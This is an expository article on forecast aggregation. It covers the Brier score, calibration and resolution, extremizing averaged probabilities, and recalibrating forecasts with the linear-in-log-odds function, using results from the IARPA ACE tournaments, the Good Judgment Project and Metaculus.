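# Correcting forecasters' probabilities by statistics versus training forecasters to be more accurate

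## Forecasting tournaments and how accuracy is scored

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that a government falls before the end of the year. Intelligence agencies need many such forecasts on matters where there is too little data to fit a statistical model, so they rely on people's judgement. People are often overconfident, and they tend to neglect the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind happen. To get more accurate forecasts, an organization can correct the numbers statistically by averaging them, giving some forecasters more weight than others, or adjusting the result with a formula fitted to past outcomes. It can also help the forecasters improve through training, feedback and practice.

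One real forecasting question from 2011 was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Suppose five people put the chance at 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90% (these numbers are invented), for an average of 75%. A statistician might find that past events to which the group gave an average of 75% happened about 85% of the time, and so report 85%. A trainer would teach the person who said 60% to ask how often prime ministers in that much trouble survive another few months. That person's next forecast may then be more accurate, and the group's average will move without anyone correcting it. Berlusconi resigned in November 2011, so either approach would have helped here. An organization can also do both, and then it matters how much the second adds to the first.

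Most of the evidence comes from a series of contests that the US intelligence community paid for between 2011 and 2015. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credited training with an advantage of about 10% for the winning team, and better statistical methods of combining forecasts with about 35%. These figures do not clearly show that statistics helped more, because they have different baselines. The 10% is the advantage of people who took a short course over people who did not, while the 35% is the advantage of a sophisticated average of the crowd's forecasts over a plain one.

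### The ACE tournaments

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In June 2010 it called for proposals to combine the judgements of many scattered analysts into one accurate forecast (*Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program*, 2010). Each team had to beat an unweighted average of a separate group's forecasts by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third. The call left much less room for improving the forecasters, because training time would be short and all training had to run inside the team's software. ACE therefore began as a contest in aggregation, and what it showed about training comes largely from experiments that one team chose to run during the program.

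That team was the Good Judgment Project (GJP), which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped to lead. It competed against four other research programmes on the same questions and won. The contest ran from September 2011 to May 2015, in four seasons of eight to ten months each. IARPA scored each team on its combined forecasts but let it decide how to produce them, so the GJP was able to assign its volunteers at random to different conditions, such as with or without training, and alone or in teams. Its papers therefore report the accuracy of both individuals and the combined forecast, and a method that improves individual accuracy may not improve the combined forecast by as much.

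Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that 2,246 volunteers started the first season. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests to take part. Some 83% were men, and almost two thirds had postgraduate training. Those who answered enough questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of their accuracy. Leader boards encouraged competition, which may have given forecasters a motive to misstate their probabilities in order to rank higher. At the end of each season the GJP put its top 2%, the "superforecasters", together in elite teams. IARPA had asked for study populations that resembled its analysts, and the volunteers probably did in education. But they forecast for fun, so training that works on them may work less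 well on staff whose managers send them to it.

IARPA wrote or selected the questions, 100 to 150 a year and over 500 in all, on subjects such as elections, wars, disease outbreaks, oil prices and the Eurozone crisis. Each had a deadline and wording precise enough to settle the answer. One asked about a "significant" outbreak of bird flu in China in 2012 and defined significant as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Of the 199 questions in the first two seasons, 150 had a yes-or-no answer. The rest offered three to five answers, or asked about one event on the condition that another happened first. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, though some closed within a week and one ran for 418 days.

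Volunteers could change their forecast whenever they liked until the question closed. If they didn't, their last forecast counted for each following day. Most rarely made changes. In the first season, volunteers averaged 1.5 forecasts per question, while superforecasters in the second season averaged 7.8.

IARPA released the GJP's forecasts to the public in 2017. The release has been very useful to statisticians, but it also means that many papers that appear to confirm each other use forecasts from the same volunteers on the same questions.

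### The Brier score

The tournaments used a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave Berlusconi's departure a 90% chance scored (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Had he stayed, the same forecast would have scored (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

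That version runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", and runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question the two gaps are equal, so the original score is twice the other.

| Forecast that the event will happen | Outcome | 0 to 1 scale | 0 to 2 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | happens | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 90% | does not happen | 0.81 | 1.62 |
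| 50% | either | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The papers use different versions of the Brier score, so comparing their scores directly can be wrong by a factor of two. IARPA's contest and most of the GJP's own papers use the 0 to 2 scale. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses it because the one-term version, which runs from 0 to 1, works only for questions with two answers. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), which analyses forecasts by the GJP's superforecasters, uses the 0 to 1 scale. Project members Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mix the two in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. They write out the two-term formula for a 60% forecast but print 0.16 and 0.36 as the possible results, where the formula gives 0.32 and 0.72. Percentage improvements are safer to compare, because the doubling cancels out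 on yes-or-no questions.

Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53 on the 0 to 2 scale in the GJP's first two seasons, slightly above 0.50 because some questions had more than two answers. Mellers, Stone and colleagues report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the volunteers averaged 0.30.

Forecasters could change their forecasts daily, so IARPA scored them daily. It averaged the daily scores over the days each question was open, and then averaged over questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that IARPA used two steps because averaging all the days at once would have given the longest questions too much weight. Daily scoring rewards people who are right early. On the 0 to 1 scale, someone who gave Berlusconi's exit 60% for forty days and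 90% for the last twenty would average 0.11, while someone at 90% throughout would average 0.01.

A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of skill, because luck evens out only over many questions. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The GJP's best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the time left for a clash shrank. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which resolved the question as yes. Trained teams, though more careful, scored worse on the question (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31). Those are the scores of someone who stays at 15% throughout and someone who stays at 19%.

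Volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so a person who picked only easy ones would look very accurate on the raw score. The GJP's researchers therefore standardized scores within each question by subtracting the question's average score from each person's score and dividing by the spread of scores. Zero is then average, and a negative number is better than average. If the average is 0.05 on an easy question and 0.60 on a hard one, a score of 0.10 on the easy question is poor and a score of 0.50 on the hard one is good. Standardized scores show only how forecasters did relative to each other, and they cannot fully remove the advantage of someone who picks the questions they know most about.

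### Why the score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score has this property, and the proof is short. Say a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q. On the 0 to 1 scale the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than one's true belief worsens the expected score, which makes the rule "strictly" proper. A forecaster whose true belief is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 when reporting 70%, 0.25 when hedging to 50%, and 0.30 when reporting 100%.

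Not every scoring rule has this property. If the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, with no squaring, the same forecaster would do best by claiming 100%. Doubling the Brier score keeps it proper because, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) notes, a linear function of a proper score is also proper. The logarithmic and spherical scores are proper too. The logarithmic score penalizes extreme mistakes more than Brier's does, and the spherical score penalizes them less. The main results of the GJP's first two seasons held under all three.

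The guarantee covers only people who want the lowest expected score. It does not cover someone who wants to finish first.

### Calibration and resolution

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons, and those reasons matter when choosing between statistical correction and training. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A calibrated forecaster's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. The GJP's volunteers were well calibrated overall but overconfident when they claimed certainty. When they said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. Resolution is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Someone who gives the overall base rate for every question can be perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

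The Brier score splits exactly into these parts and a third. Sort the N forecasts into groups k, where the n_k forecasts in a group all state the same probability f_k. Let o_k be the share of events in that group that happened, and o the share that happened overall. Then, on the 0 to 1 scale,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is calibration error, where zero is perfect. The second is resolution, which carries a minus sign because higher resolution lowers the score. The last is variability, which depends only on the questions and equals the score of someone who always gives the overall base rate. Some papers call these terms reliability, discrimination and uncertainty.

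Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, half of which turn out "yes". She says 90% on 50 of them, and 40 of those happen. She says 10% on the other 50, and 10 of those happen. Her calibration error is 0.01, her resolution 0.09 and the variability 0.25, so her score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. A statistician who knew her habits could replace every 90% with 80% and every 10% with 20%, which would remove the calibration error and bring the score to 0.16. Further relabelling wouldn't help, because the two groups would still contain the same events. If she learned to sort the questions better, so that 45 of the events she put at 90% happened and only 5 of those she put at 10% did, her score would be 0.09. Relabelling one person's forecasts can correct calibration but can't improve resolution. Combining several people's forecasts can improve resolution, since each person may know something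 the others don't.

Poor calibration can outweigh good resolution in real forecasting systems too. Merkle and Hartman split the scores of four systems from the ACE contest on 76 questions into components. The system with the best resolution (0.607) also had the worst calibration error (0.198), and it came last, with a score of 0.353 against 0.320 for the best. It would have come first if its calibration error had been as low as the winner's 0.149.

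These components are less reliable than the score itself. They depend on how finely the analyst groups the forecasts. In the same data, rounding to the nearest 10% instead of the nearest 5% shifted both by about 0.02. And in a tournament that mixes coups with oil prices, the overall share of "yes" answers has no natural meaning, because asking whether Bashar al-Assad will stay in power, instead of whether he will fall, turns a yes into a no. That share is also called the base rate, but it differs from the base rate a forecaster looks up for one kind of event, such as deadly clashes at sea. Comparing calibration between groups in one study is reasonable, but comparing it between papers usually isn't.

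### Log odds

Percentages are awkward for correcting forecasts because they stop at 0 and 100. Adding ten points works for a forecast of 50% but would turn 95% into an impossible 105%. Statisticians therefore often convert a probability p to its log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper or lower limit.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
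| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

On this scale the step from 50% to 75% is as large as the step from 75% to 90%, and the step from 90% to 99% is about twice as large. The five Berlusconi forecasts have an average log odds of 1.19, which converts back to 77%, a little above their plain average of 75%. Multiplying 1.19 by 1.5 gives 1.78, or 86%. This kind of correction can move a forecast as close to certainty as the analyst chooses without passing 100%. A forecast of 100% has infinite log odds, and a single one would make the average infinite whatever the others forecast, so an analyst first has to lower such forecasts to something like 99%.

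## Why averaged forecasts are too cautious, and how extremizing corrects them

When several people forecast the same event, the average of their probabilities is usually too close to 50%. Events that the group puts at 75% tend to happen more often than that, and events it puts at 25% tend to happen less often. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. It can help even though individual forecasters are often overconfident, because averaging their probabilities often removes more confidence than they had in excess.

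### Where the confidence goes

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute the problem partly to the fact that the probability scale has ends. Suppose the best possible forecast on some question is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. One forecaster gives exactly that, a second gives odds four times too high (76 to 1, or 98.7%), and a third gives odds four times too low (4.75 to 1, or 82.6%). The two errors are equally large as ratios, but the second forecast is only about 4 percentage points too high while the third is about 12 too low, so the three average 92.1%. Random error therefore pulls an average towards 50% even when it is as likely to raise the odds as to lower them. The median of the three forecasts is still 95%, and so is the average of their log odds once converted back to a probability.

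The other reason Baron and colleagues give applies to the mean, the median and the mean log odds alike. A careful forecaster knows she has seen only part of the evidence, so she rightly keeps her probability closer to 50% to allow for the rest. But other members of the group may have the evidence she lacks, and averaging keeps each person's caution without accounting for what the others know.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar give an example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. A basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, flips it and gets heads, which makes the chance that it is the two-headed coin 2/3. If two people watched that flip, both say 2/3, which is also the right joint forecast. If each of them watched a different flip of the same coin, and both flips came up heads, each still says 2/3, but the right joint forecast is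 4/5. Averaging gives 2/3 in both cases. Nobody can tell from the two forecasts alone which case applies, so anyone who extremizes has to assume or estimate how much evidence the forecasters share.

The two causes are hard to separate in practice, since both leave the average too close to the middle. Baron and colleagues suggest comparing the mean with the median, because random error at the ends of the scale distorts only the mean. If the mean needs much more correction than the median, random error explains much of why the mean is too close to the middle.

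### The proof that averages are underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more calibrated forecasts is never calibrated itself, unless the forecasts are always the same. The average is also too close to the base rate. The argument is short. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let X₁ to X_N be the forecasts, let M be their average, and let E stand for the average over many questions. Among the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, 70% happen, and the same goes for every other number she uses, so E[X_j·Y] = E[X_j²]. Averaging over the forecasters gives

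E[M·Y] = (1/N) Σ E[X_j²] > E[M²].

The inequality holds because the average of several squares is larger than the square of the average whenever the numbers differ. For example, the squares of 60% and 80% average 0.50, while the square of 70% is 0.49. M is therefore not calibrated, since calibration would make E[M·Y] and E[M²] equal. The inequality also shows that M tends to be too close to the base rate. M and Y both average out at the base rate, so when M is ten points above it, the event tends to be more than ten points likelier than the base rate. The same argument applies when the forecasts are weighted unequally.

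*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the result to forecasts of any quantity, such as economic growth, and interpreted it in terms of how much forecasts vary. A calibrated forecaster with no information gives the base rate every time, and one with more information moves further from it, up or down depending on the question. A forecast that pooled everything the group knew should therefore vary from question to question at least as much as that of its best-informed member. Averages and medians vary less than that. They are good at cancelling small mistakes but don't combine the forecasters' evidence.

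The proof assumes calibrated forecasters, and real ones often aren't. Suppose that half of all events happen, and that before each event five forecasters each get a separate hint that points the right way 70% of the time. A calibrated forecaster would say 70% or 30%, but these five are overconfident and say 80% or 20%.

| Forecasters who say 80% | Average forecast | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|
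| 5 of 5 | 80% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 68% | 93% |
| 3 of 5 | 56% | 70% |

Each forecaster's 80% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, yet the average is too cautious in every row. If all five had seen the same hint, they would always have agreed, and their average would have been just as overconfident as they were. So whether overconfident people produce an underconfident average depends on how much their evidence differs. The GJP's volunteers were overconfident when they claimed certainty, but extremizing still generally improved their averages, which suggests that they had different information.

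### Raising the odds to a power

The usual way to extremize is to turn the combined forecast p into odds, raise the odds to a power a, and convert back:

q = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

This multiplies the log odds by a. An exponent of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a larger one pushes it towards 0% or 100%. An exponent below 1 pulls it towards 50%, which improves some sets of forecasts. Researchers had used the formula since at least 1978, long before the forecasting tournaments.

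Suppose five forecasters all start at 50% before seeing any evidence, and all end up at 70%. Their average is 70%, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Raising these odds to an exponent of 2.5 gives 8.3 to 1, or 89%. If their evidence were fully independent, each person's share would multiply the odds by 2.33, and the five together would bring them to 69 to 1, or 99%, which is the same as using an exponent of 5. If their evidence were identical, the right exponent would be 1. An exponent of 2.5 thus treats the five as having two and a half people's worth of independent evidence, and this comparison can help in judging whether a proposed exponent is sensible.

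In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) fitted the exponent to data. They assumed that an event has some ideal log odds L, and that each forecaster reports L/a plus a random error of their own. Averaging the log odds of many forecasters cancels the random errors and leaves L/a, so the analyst multiplies by a to recover L:

log odds of the combined forecast = a × (1/N) Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

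The analyst chooses the value of a that makes the known outcomes of past questions most likely. Fitting only one number limits how much the formula can adapt to quirks of those questions. On the forecasts of more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events, the formula was more accurate than several widely used ways of combining forecasts. Other analysts also fit a second number to correct a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low.

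Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested exponents on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Exponents of 1.50 to 1.55 worked best on the average log odds, and 1.60 worked best on the average of the plain probabilities. This small difference is in the direction that Baron and colleagues' argument would predict, because the ends of the probability scale also affect an average of probabilities. Sevilla also notes that an exponent of about 1.73 falls within the confidence interval that Satopää and colleagues estimated for their geopolitical questions. An exponent of 2.5 is therefore high for a general rule, though it may suit a group with unusually varied evidence.

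Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar criticize the idea behind the logit model, which Satopää and Ungar had helped to build. The model assumes that all forecasters see the same ideal probability with a random error, as if they applied one procedure to the same facts and made many small mistakes. People more often disagree because they have different information, as when one has read about the economy and another about the candidates. Fitting an exponent also doesn't show why it is 1.5 in one group and might be 2.5 in another.

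### How much evidence forecasters share

Their alternative, the partial-information model, assumes a pool of many small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the pool and reports the chance that the total is positive, given what she has seen. Any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. Forecasters who have the same facts but use different parts of them are also treated as having different evidence.

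The model works on the probit scale, which gives each probability as a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On that scale 50% is 0, 70% is 0.52, and there are no end points, so it behaves much like log odds. The analyst averages the forecasts on this scale and then multiplies the average by

α = γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − δγ), where γ = N / ((N − 1)λ + 1).

Here γ acts as the effective number of separate forecasters. With no shared evidence it equals N, and with fully shared evidence it equals 1, in which case α is 1 too and the average needs no correction. For five forecasters who all say 70% and who each see a tenth of the pool, the results are these:

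| Evidence that any two forecasters share | Multiplier α | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 70% |
| 80% | 1.20 | 74% |
| 50% | 1.73 | 82% |
| 20% | 3.10 | 95% |

The multiplier also rises with how much each person knows. If each of the five sees 30% of the pool and any two share half of what they see, α is 1.97 instead of 1.73. When the group knows more, less unknown evidence remains that could overturn its conclusion.

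Based on these two quantities, an analyst should extremize more when a group is large, varied and expert, and less when its members work closely together, read the same sources or face a very hard question. In the model, extremizing may not help on a given question, because the right multiplier can fall below 1 and depends on evidence that no one sees in full. But whenever some forecasters know more than others, the right multiplier is more likely than not to be above 1.

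An analyst can estimate δ and λ from a handful of forecasts on a single question because people who know more tend to give forecasts further from 50%, and people who share evidence tend to give similar forecasts. A cluster of forecasts around 85% therefore suggests well-informed people with much the same evidence, so their average needs only modest extremizing. The analyst needs no past outcomes, which is an advantage over the logit model when a question is unlike earlier ones.

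Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tried this on 44 superforecasters in the GJP's second season, who answered 123 questions, with 17 to 34 forecasts on each. On the 0 to 1 scale, the plain average scored 0.132, the average log odds 0.128 and the partial-information model 0.123. Always giving the base rate would have scored 0.152. The model improved both parts of the score, cutting the calibration error from 0.026 to 0.020 and raising resolution from 0.045 to 0.049. These results are encouraging, but only 23 of the events happened, so a few questions could account for much of the difference. They also compared the model only with plain averages and not with a fitted exponent, so we can't tell from this test whether the more complex model beats the logit model where past outcomes exist.

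The model also explains why, in the GJP's data, the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. The members know a great deal and share it, so each forecast already contains most of what the team knows. Averages also needed less correction when forecasters rated their own expertise highly. For the 44 superforecasters, the model still improved on the plain average by about 7%, perhaps because people in different teams had not shared everything they knew.

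A simulation by Satopää and Ungar shows that the benefit of extremizing depends heavily on how much evidence forecasters share. They simulated five forecasters of a numerical quantity, each of whom knew between 12% and 20% of the relevant information, and fitted both the weights and the multiplier on 10,000 trial questions before testing them on another 10,000. When the five had no evidence in common, the best multiplier was about 5, and extremizing cut the squared error of the best weighted average from 0.70 to 0.20. When they shared most of their evidence, the best multiplier was 1.3 and the error fell only from 0.79 to 0.78. An ideal combination would have reached 0.68 in the second case because it subtracts the evidence that everyone has already counted, which extremizing a weighted average can't do.

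### Choosing a multiplier without knowing the overlap

An analyst with no past outcomes to fit and no good idea of the overlap still has to pick a number. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, approached this as a game against an opponent. The analyst commits to a method, the opponent then chooses whatever pattern of evidence makes that method do worst, and the best method is the one that holds up best under this treatment. The method they studied stretches the average in a straight line away from the prior b, by a factor d:

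combined forecast = b + d × (average − b).

The opponent needs some restraint, or no method works. Suppose two people each flip a coin in private, and the question is whether the flips differ. Each of them says 50%, whatever their own coin showed, although together they know the answer for certain. Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases by requiring, roughly, that evidence has diminishing returns, so that what one more forecaster knows is worth less the more the others have already revealed. For k forecasters the factor that gives the strongest guarantee in their analysis is then

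d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1).

| Forecasters | Factor d |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 1.72 |
| no limit | √3 ≈ 1.73 |

The factor levels off because the same rule has to work whether forecasters' evidence is independent or shared. A hundred forecasters with independent evidence could justify a factor of 100, since each would have moved only a hundredth of the way to the forecast that their combined evidence supports. But if they all have the same evidence, the right factor is 1. The rule has to stay closer to 1 because stretching the average far too much does more damage than stretching it too little.

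In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, an economy grows by 3% in an average year, and three models predict growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1% for the next year. The predictions average 1.3%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.42 moves the combined forecast further from the usual 3%, to 0.6%.

One way to score a method is by the share of the possible improvement on the prior that it guarantees, where the possible improvement is what someone with all the forecasters' evidence would achieve. With three forecasters, picking one at random guarantees 33%, averaging guarantees 52%, and extremizing the average guarantees 60%. No method that lacks the prior can guarantee more than 56%, so much of extremizing's gain over averaging depends on knowing the prior, which is the point it pushes the average away from.

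The theorem concerns plain averages of quantities such as growth rates. Extremizing probabilities linearly in the same way can push them past 100%. For example, an average of 90% with a prior of 20% and a factor of 1.73 would become 141%. Sevilla therefore applied the factor to log odds, which is reasonable but goes beyond what Neyman and Roughgarden proved. Neyman advised choosing the factor from data where possible. He also suspected that a formula that extremizes less when forecasters agree closely would do better than any fixed factor, because close agreement is a sign of shared evidence, as in the partial-information model.

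### Stretching from 50% or from the base rate

Raising the odds to a power moves every forecast away from 50%. Satopää and Ungar instead define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate, and in Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem, too, the averaged forecast is too close to the base rate. The two moves always go in the same direction only if the base rate is 50%. In Satopää and Ungar's example, it rains on 20% of days in a region, and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Moving away from 50% would lower the forecast. But 30% is high for that region, so the forecasters must have seen some sign of rain, and the combined forecast should go up.

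To stretch from a base rate b on the log-odds scale, the analyst multiplies only the distance from b:

log odds of the result = log odds of b + a × (log odds of the average − log odds of b).

If five forecasters all say 30% when the base rate is 20%, extremizing their average away from 50% with an exponent of 2.5 gives 11%. Extremizing it away from the base rate with the same exponent gives 49%. Each forecaster's evidence has raised the odds from 1:4 to 3:7, a factor of 1.71. Raising that factor to the power of 2.5 gives 3.85, which brings the odds from 1:4 to just short of even. If the forecasters' evidence were fully independent, the right answer would be 79%. The starting point matters at other averages too.

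| Average forecast | Stretched from 50% | Stretched from a base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 20% | 3% | 20% |
| 30% | 11% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 89% |
| 70% | 89% | 99% |

The two methods move an average of 30% in opposite directions, as they do any average between the base rate and 50%. When the average is below 20%, both lower it, but stretching away from 50% lowers it much more.

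The right answer depends on where the forecasters started. If they started at 20% and saw signs of rain, 49% is sensible. If they ignored the base rate, started near 50% and lowered their forecasts because the sky looked clear, the answer should be well below 30%. People tend to neglect base rates, so extremizing away from 50% may suit untrained forecasters better than the theory implies. Forecasters who have learned to start with the base rate are closer to the theory's assumptions, so extremizing away from the base rate should suit them better.

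It is also unclear which base rate to use. Rain has an obvious one, but a tournament's overall share of "yes" answers depends on how its questions are worded. Suppose that this share is 36% and the exponent is 1.5. If the question is whether a leader will fall and the average forecast is 30%, stretching from 36% gives 27%. If the question is whether the leader will stay, the same forecasters say 70%, and the formula turns that into 83%, which implies a 17% chance of a fall. Stretching from 50% gives a 22% chance of a fall under either wording. Using the overall share makes sense only where question writers follow a steady habit, such as usually asking whether something will change.

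Metaculus seems to be such a place. Sevilla scored several methods on its 899 questions, 36% of which had resolved "yes", and gave recent forecasts more weight than old ones. The scores are on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always forecasting 36% | 0.230 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 |
| Average of log odds | 0.116 |
| Average of log odds, stretched from 50% | 0.111 |
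| Average of log odds, stretched from 36% | 0.106 |

Both of the stretched versions in the table use Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which was not derived from these questions. An exponent of 1.55, which Sevilla had fitted to the same questions it was scored on, did no better than their factor when both stretched from 50%. Switching to log odds, extremizing, and starting from the base rate each improved the score by 4% or 5%. The gain from using the base rate is the least certain, because Sevilla took the 36% from the answers to the same questions, which no one would have known in advance. The share of "yes" answers had been fairly stable over time, so an analyst could probably have guessed it. Even so, Sevilla recommends stretching from the base rate hesitantly, and only where that share is known to be steady.

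Commenters on Sevilla's post thought 50% was just as arbitrary, and one proposed ways to find a better starting point for each question. If a site asks the same question twice, the final forecast from the first round could serve as the starting point for the second. Or an organization could train a group of people in calibration, have them answer without much research, and push the experts' average away from that group's average.

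## Recalibrating each forecaster or recalibrating the average

Extremizing can only move forecasts closer to certainty or further from it, so it does little for people who lean in one direction, such as those who expect dramatic events more often than they occur. A correction with two adjustable numbers can deal with both this lean and overconfidence or underconfidence. An analyst can apply it to each person's forecasts before combining them, or to the group's average afterwards.

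### The linear-in-log-odds function

The usual choice is the linear-in-log-odds function, which turns a forecast p into

c(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

Psychologists had long used it to describe how people distort probabilities when they gamble. On the log-odds scale it is a straight line:

log odds of c(p) = γ × (log odds of p) + log δ.

The slope γ controls how spread out the forecasts are. The other number, δ, multiplies the odds, so it raises every forecast when it is above 1 and lowers every forecast when it is below 1. When δ is 1, the function becomes the extremizing formula, with γ as the exponent. If both are 1, the forecasts don't change.

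A forecast of 70% becomes 57% when γ = 1.158 and δ = 0.497, values that researchers fitted to a large set of real forecasts. The log odds of 70% are 0.847, and multiplying them by γ gives 0.981. Adding the logarithm of δ, which is −0.699, gives 0.282, the log odds of 57%. The table compares this curve with two simpler ones.

| Original forecast | γ = 2, δ = 1 | γ = 1, δ = 0.5 | γ = 1.158, δ = 0.497 |
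|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| 30% | 16% | 18% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 70% | 84% | 54% | 57% |
| 90% | 99% | 82% | 86% |

To fit the curve, the analyst chooses the γ and δ that make the known outcomes of past questions most likely. Suppose there are only two past questions, and the group gave 70% to an event that did not happen and 80% to one that did. Before recalibration, these forecasts gave the actual pair of outcomes a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the forecasts become 54% and 67%, and the probability of the same outcomes rises to 0.31, so this curve fits better. In practice, the analyst uses many more questions. The method is equivalent to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the log odds of the forecast as the only input.

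Unless δ is 1, the analyst has to be consistent about what counts as the event. The fitted curve turns a 70% chance that a leader will fall into 57%, and the 30% chance that the leader will stay into 16%, so the two no longer add up to 100%. The analyst can avoid this by recalibrating only the probability that the event will happen and giving the rest to the other answer. Rewording every question to ask the opposite does no harm, since the best δ becomes 1/δ. But if half the questions ask whether something will change and the other half whether it will stay the same, a general tendency to expect too much change will largely cancel out, and the curve won't correct it.

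### A test on 176 questions

Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, compared several ways of using the function. Their data came from 1,401 volunteers who forecast for a team in the ACE programme other than the GJP. The volunteers logged on to a website when they liked and answered whichever questions interested them. Turner and colleagues kept 176 questions, all asking whether something would happen by a certain date, such as whether Greece would default on its debt in July 2011. They left out questions that asked whether things would stay as they were, and questions about events that could only happen on one date, such as which of two films would earn more on its opening weekend.

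To avoid judging a curve on the questions used to fit it, they divided the questions at random into ten parts. They fitted each method on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every part had been tested. They changed forecasts of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%. The plain average scored about 0.153 on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Method | Brier score | Improvement on the plain average |
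|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Separate curve for each person, then average the probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
| Separate curve for each person, then average the log odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

Recalibrating each forecast with one shared curve and then averaging the log odds beat the plain average on 86% of the questions. Using a separate curve for each person instead beat it on 85%. We can be confident that recalibration helped here, but less confident about which of the better methods is best. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from averaging first and then recalibrating runs from 8.8% to 35.4%, which includes the 26.7% gain from the shared curve on log odds. None of the methods averaged the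 log odds without recalibrating, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the curve and how much from switching to log odds. On Metaculus, as the previous section described, that switch alone improved the score by about 5%.

The choice of questions probably made the gains larger. Most of the events did not happen, and the volunteers had overestimated how likely they were, so a curve that lowers most forecasts does very well. The curve fitted to the plain averages lowered every average below about 68% and raised those above it. It would not suit a set of questions where most of the events happen.

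This bears on whether to stretch forecasts from 50% or from the base rate. Any linear-in-log-odds curve with a slope other than 1 is equivalent to stretching forecasts away from the point that the curve leaves unchanged. For these averages that point was 68%, well above the base rate. An average forecast of 45%, for example, needed to go down, but stretching from a base rate of 30% would have raised it. Stretching from the base rate, as theory recommends, worked on Metaculus but would have failed here, apparently because Turner and colleagues' volunteers paid too little attention to how rarely such events happen.

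### When the order matters

Suppose one forecaster says 50% and another says 90%, and the curve has γ = 2 and δ = 1. If we average the probabilities first, we get 70%, which the curve turns into 84%. If we recalibrate first, 50% stays at 50% and 90% becomes 99%, for an average of 74%. The results differ because the average of points on a bent curve usually does not lie on the curve.

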